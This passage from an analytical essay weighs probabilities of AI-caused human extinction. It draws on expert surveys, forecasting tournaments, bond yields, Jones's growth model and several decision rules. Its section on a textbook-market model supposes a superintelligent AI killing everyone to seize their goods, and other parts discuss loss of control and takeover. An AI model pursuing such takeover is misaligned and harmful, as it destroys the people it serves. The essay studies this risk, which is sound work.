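The estimates of the natural rate that Christensen and Rudebusch chart are all around 3 per cent or lower. Investors as a group are therefore very unlikely to expect an even chance of extinction within ten years, or to be confident of 10 per cent growth. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

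Smaller probabilities are much harder to exclude. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years would raise the 30-year yield by about as much as a forecast rise in the budget deficit of 1.4 per cent of GDP, based on an earlier estimate that Christensen and Rudebusch cite. At γ = 1, a 10 per cent chance that growth jumps to 10 per cent a year after the first decade would add only 0.28 percentage points to that yield. Ageing populations, foreign saving and government debt can move rates by more. Christensen and Rudebusch could trace only about a fifth of the recent rise in the natural rate to fiscal news and none to AI or monetary policy, and they call the rest a puzzle.

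Raising the ten-year risk from 1 to 10 per cent increases the corrected budget in Jones's model from zero to 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, but it would change a ten-year yield by just under one percentage point. Estimates of the natural rate from the four financial models that Christensen and Rudebusch use differ by about that much.

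## Where the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from

Jones's planner with γ = 2 should use AI if it has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction and refuse it if the chance is 10 per cent, but we cannot tell from bond yields which probability is right. Past accidents are little help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would apply only to present technology. Analysts therefore get their probabilities by asking people.

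### Surveys and tournaments

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Many received one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent. Across all three wordings, 26 per cent of researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

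In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither materially changed the other's views. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a newer panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

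| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
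| 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 10% | 18.3% |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | – |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | – |

Only the tournament figures are for extinction alone. The surveys also count permanent disempowerment, and the 2026 panel's definition of catastrophe includes events that could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive. Jones's limit of 4.9 per cent is for extinction, so comparing it with a survey median of 5 or 10 per cent overstates the risk of extinction by an unknown amount.

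The panel's two figures support the claim that AI's gains and dangers come from the same source. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which is what the growth models assume. The experts think a catastrophe is five times as likely in that scenario as in the slow one.

### Who answers, and what they read first

Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, and only 10 per cent replied to the later survey. If the other 85 per cent in 2023 would have given an average answer of 1 per cent, the average for everyone contacted would be about 3.3 per cent instead of 16.2. That is an extreme assumption. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that worried researchers would not be the most likely to accept, paid people to respond, and found no sign of a large bias where they checked. Portfolio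 notes that leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names, so the later sample may also miss people who know the newest systems best.

Survey results can be heavily skewed when people choose to take part because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent to nearly the same question the 2023 researchers answered, for whom the median was 5 per cent. Interviews with staff of AI companies have a similar weakness. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews in which one former employee put the chance of extinction at about half. The interviewers admit that they found people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

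The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 the median was 10 per cent for a catastrophe caused by loss of control, but 5 per cent for one that AI caused in any way. The second category includes the first, so the first cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events.

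A good track record would help show whom to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts had done equally well overall. This gives no reason to prefer either the 0.38 per cent or the 3 per cent estimate. More relevant evidence may come soon, because the 2026 panel forecast smaller AI disasters that can be checked. Its experts gave a 62 per cent chance, and its superforecasters 70 per cent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. But skill at predicting such events may not carry over to predicting extinction.

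### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction caused by AI has happened. Astronomers can combine thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements in the tournament varied widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less.

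They also argue that no one could ever identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks from an ordinary track record. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but while one always reports it, the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then their scores differ very little. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart.

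The number is so large because almost all of those events are common. If the second forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events that were really one-in-a-million risks, probably none would happen. If the forecaster were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so a few hundred rare events can expose the exaggeration. But forecasters don't have a few hundred events that resemble an AI takeover, which is again the problem of the missing comparison class.

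Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would certainly burden companies and users in order to prevent a speculative harm. This is a good argument against basing a ban on a survey median. But a company that exposes people to a risk of death owes them reasons too, and its hunch that its system is safe is no better than a forecaster's. The argument is also weaker against spending on research, since governments routinely fund research with uncertain results.

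A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty can be used to argue for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgement about probabilities. A government that declines to name a probability still acts on one. If it accepts Jones's model with γ = 2 and lets AI go ahead, it acts as if the risk were below 4.9 per cent. If it refuses to pay for the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package, it acts as if $10 billion of safety work would lower the chance of extinction by less than three in a million. Stating the probability lets other people challenge it, though it does not make it more accurate. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well.

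Another reader raised a problem that better surveys would not solve. To choose a policy, a government needs to know the risk with the policy and the risk without it, but the surveys give a single figure that already reflects the precautions each respondent expects. If researchers say 5 per cent because they expect strict regulation, a government would be wrong to treat that figure as a reason not to regulate. Climate scientists can define a future without new policies, but this is harder for AI because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

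Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that even a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe would lead a cost-benefit analyst to recommend draconian measures, such as stopping AI development. The models in this field do not support this. At a 1 per cent risk, Jones's planner with γ = 2 uses AI, and the best safety budget in the corrected version of his spending model is zero at baseline effectiveness. A 1 per cent risk justifies draconian measures only under other assumptions, such as a very large value for future generations.

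### A demand for a model

*Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the economist asking for a model of "how the world is supposed to end", like those that exist for COVID-19 and climate change. Cowen also distrusts long chains of reasoning about doom. He argues that people who keep thinking about the future become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways in which a society holds together.

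Scott Alexander quotes that argument in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* and accuses Cowen of moving from "nobody can know what will happen" to "it will be fine". The bias Cowen describes may well be real, and if so, people should lower their estimates. But it is unclear by how much, and the bias is no reason to lower them to zero.

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* models a textbook market in which people trade goods they already own. One trader is a superintelligent AI that can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading starts. Trade can never give the AI more than all the goods in the market, so there is always an equilibrium in which it kills everyone else, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

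The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, as the essay admits. It also depends on the model having no production. A commenter suggested that the AI might do better by keeping people alive to make things for it. Suppose people own goods worth 60 units to the AI, and trading with them would bring it 4 units a year. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent, the trade is worth 80 units, so the AI gains more by letting them live than by killing them and taking their goods, unless it could use their land and machines to produce as much without them.

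With a formal model, sceptics have to say which assumption they reject: that an AI could kill everyone, that its goals would favour doing so, or that it would pursue goals in this way at all. But the model contains no probability for any of these, so anyone who wanted to calculate the risk would have to go back to asking people. Even with climate models based on real data, Weitzman still had to guess about extreme warming because the distribution of possible warming has a fat tail.

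### Averaging the estimates

Since the estimates disagree, an analyst has to combine them. Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent. The chance of extinction is then

$$\tfrac12\times0.1\%+\tfrac12\times10\%=5.05\%,$$

just above the 4.9 per cent at which Jones's planner with γ = 2 should refuse AI. The planner refuses even though half the weight rests on a risk fifty times smaller than the limit. If the weight on the higher estimate fell from 50 to 48 per cent, the planner should go ahead.

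For a single decision that nobody can revisit, only the average probability of catastrophe matters. In Jones's model, welfare with AI is 341.7 units multiplied by the chance of survival, which gives 341.3 units if the risk is 0.1 per cent and 307.5 if it is 10 per cent. If the two risks are equally likely, expected welfare is 324.4 units, the same as with a known risk of 5.05 per cent and slightly less than the 325 units from refusing AI.

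Some forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root. For the same two estimates this gives about 1 per cent, and the planner should go ahead. The two methods treat extreme opinions very differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Their ordinary average is about 50 per cent. If zero means exactly zero, the average based on odds is also zero, so a single estimate of zero outweighs all the others. When the two numbers come from rival theories that are equally likely to be true, the rules of probability require the ordinary average. Averaging odds is easier to defend for pooling the opinions of people who have different evidence.

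The ordinary average can also be far from the most plausible values. Suppose AI causes a catastrophe only if three things go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the others. The average risk is 12.5 per cent, but there is an even chance that the true risk is below 1 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the average comes from the one case in eight where all three chances are high. Bates uses calculations of this kind in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to argue that averages mislead, and gives a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI. However, the one bad case in eight still counts in full for a planner who must make a single, final decision.

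The spread between the two estimates matters when people can learn before they decide. If research could show which estimate was right, the planner would use AI at 0.1 per cent and refuse it at 10 per cent. Expected welfare would rise from 325 to about 333, equivalent to a permanent 48 per cent rise in consumption. If everyone already knew that the risk was 5.05 per cent, the research would be worth nothing.

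The spread of estimates also matters when a danger lasts for many years. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving fifty years is then about 48 per cent, because it will very probably survive if the lower figure is right. An analyst who applied the average, 5.05 per cent, to every year would get only 7 per cent.

In some cases the disagreement does not change what the planner should do. If AI also halved mortality, Jones's limit would be 29 per cent, and the planner should use AI at either estimate. With Growiec and Prettner's much higher value of life, the limit at γ = 2 is about 1 in 87,000, and the planner should refuse AI at either estimate.

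### Choosing without agreed probabilities

One way to avoid averaging is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Jones's model, maximin rules out AI at any risk above zero, even one in a trillion. It would also have ruled out the RHIC particle collider, and it can rule out almost anything that could conceivably lead to disaster. But a world without AI might also die out, for example from an engineered pandemic that AI would have prevented. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both choices, and maximin cannot rank them.

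The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a bad rule for most regulation but thinks it may make sense under Knightian uncertainty, when nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe. He thinks the rule is much harder to justify if avoiding the catastrophe would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. At γ = 2, faster growth raises welfare in Jones's model by only 5 per cent, so society would give up little by refusing AI. If AI also halved mortality, it would raise welfare by 41 per cent, and the case for maximin would be weak. The case for maximin therefore still depends on γ and on how much AI would reduce mortality, although the rule is meant to avoid disputed numbers.

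It is also unclear whether the uncertainty about AI is Knightian. Every estimate in the middle half of the superforecasters' range is below 4.9 per cent, so a government that trusted them could use Jones's limit without choosing an exact figure. The AI experts' range includes values above and below the limit, so it would not settle the government's choice.

A more moderate rule is ambiguity aversion, which Lashkari suggested for safety budgets. With a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent, the planner acts as if the risk were 10 per cent and refuses AI. But if the risk of extinction without AI is also uncertain and could be as high as 10 per cent, and AI would remove that risk, the worst case is 292.5 units for refusing AI and 307.5 for using it. The same rule then recommends using AI. The result also depends on whose estimates are included in the range, because Yampolskiy's 99 per cent would be enough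 to decide the outcome.

Expected value has the opposite weakness, because a tiny probability of a vast loss can dominate every choice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. The problem is worst in calculations that count everyone who might ever live. A government could try to avoid it by ignoring all probabilities below, say, one in a million, but it would then have to allow 100,000 experiments that each had a 1 in 2 million chance of ending the world. Together they would carry a risk of nearly 5 per cent. Bounding utility works better, but the result depends on where the bound is set. The problem is less pressing for AI than for colliders, since most of the estimates in the table are above 1 per cent.

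Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who replied to them added that such policies should also work if the risk is high. Waiting for better evidence could meet both conditions. The table compares waiting with the two immediate choices in Jones's model, assuming that ten years of research would reveal the true risk.

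| Choice | Welfare if the risk is 0.1% | Welfare if the risk is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI now | 341.3 | 307.5 | 324.4 |
| Never use AI | 325.0 | 325.0 | 325.0 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 335.9 | 325.0 | 330.4 |

Waiting is never worse than refusing and has the best average outcome. It loses some of its advantage if the research is inconclusive or if people AI would have cured die in the meantime. A government acting alone does not have this option if a rival will build the AI within the decade anyway.

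A modest safety budget is more robust because it doesn't require a pause or agreement on the probability. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package would break even if it removed 0.3 per cent of the danger when the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, or 0.003 per cent of the danger when the risk is 10 per cent. Either seems achievable. A budget of 1 per cent of GDP a year would have to remove 85 per cent of the danger at the lower estimate but less than 1 per cent at the higher one, so a government considering that much spending must decide which estimate to believe.
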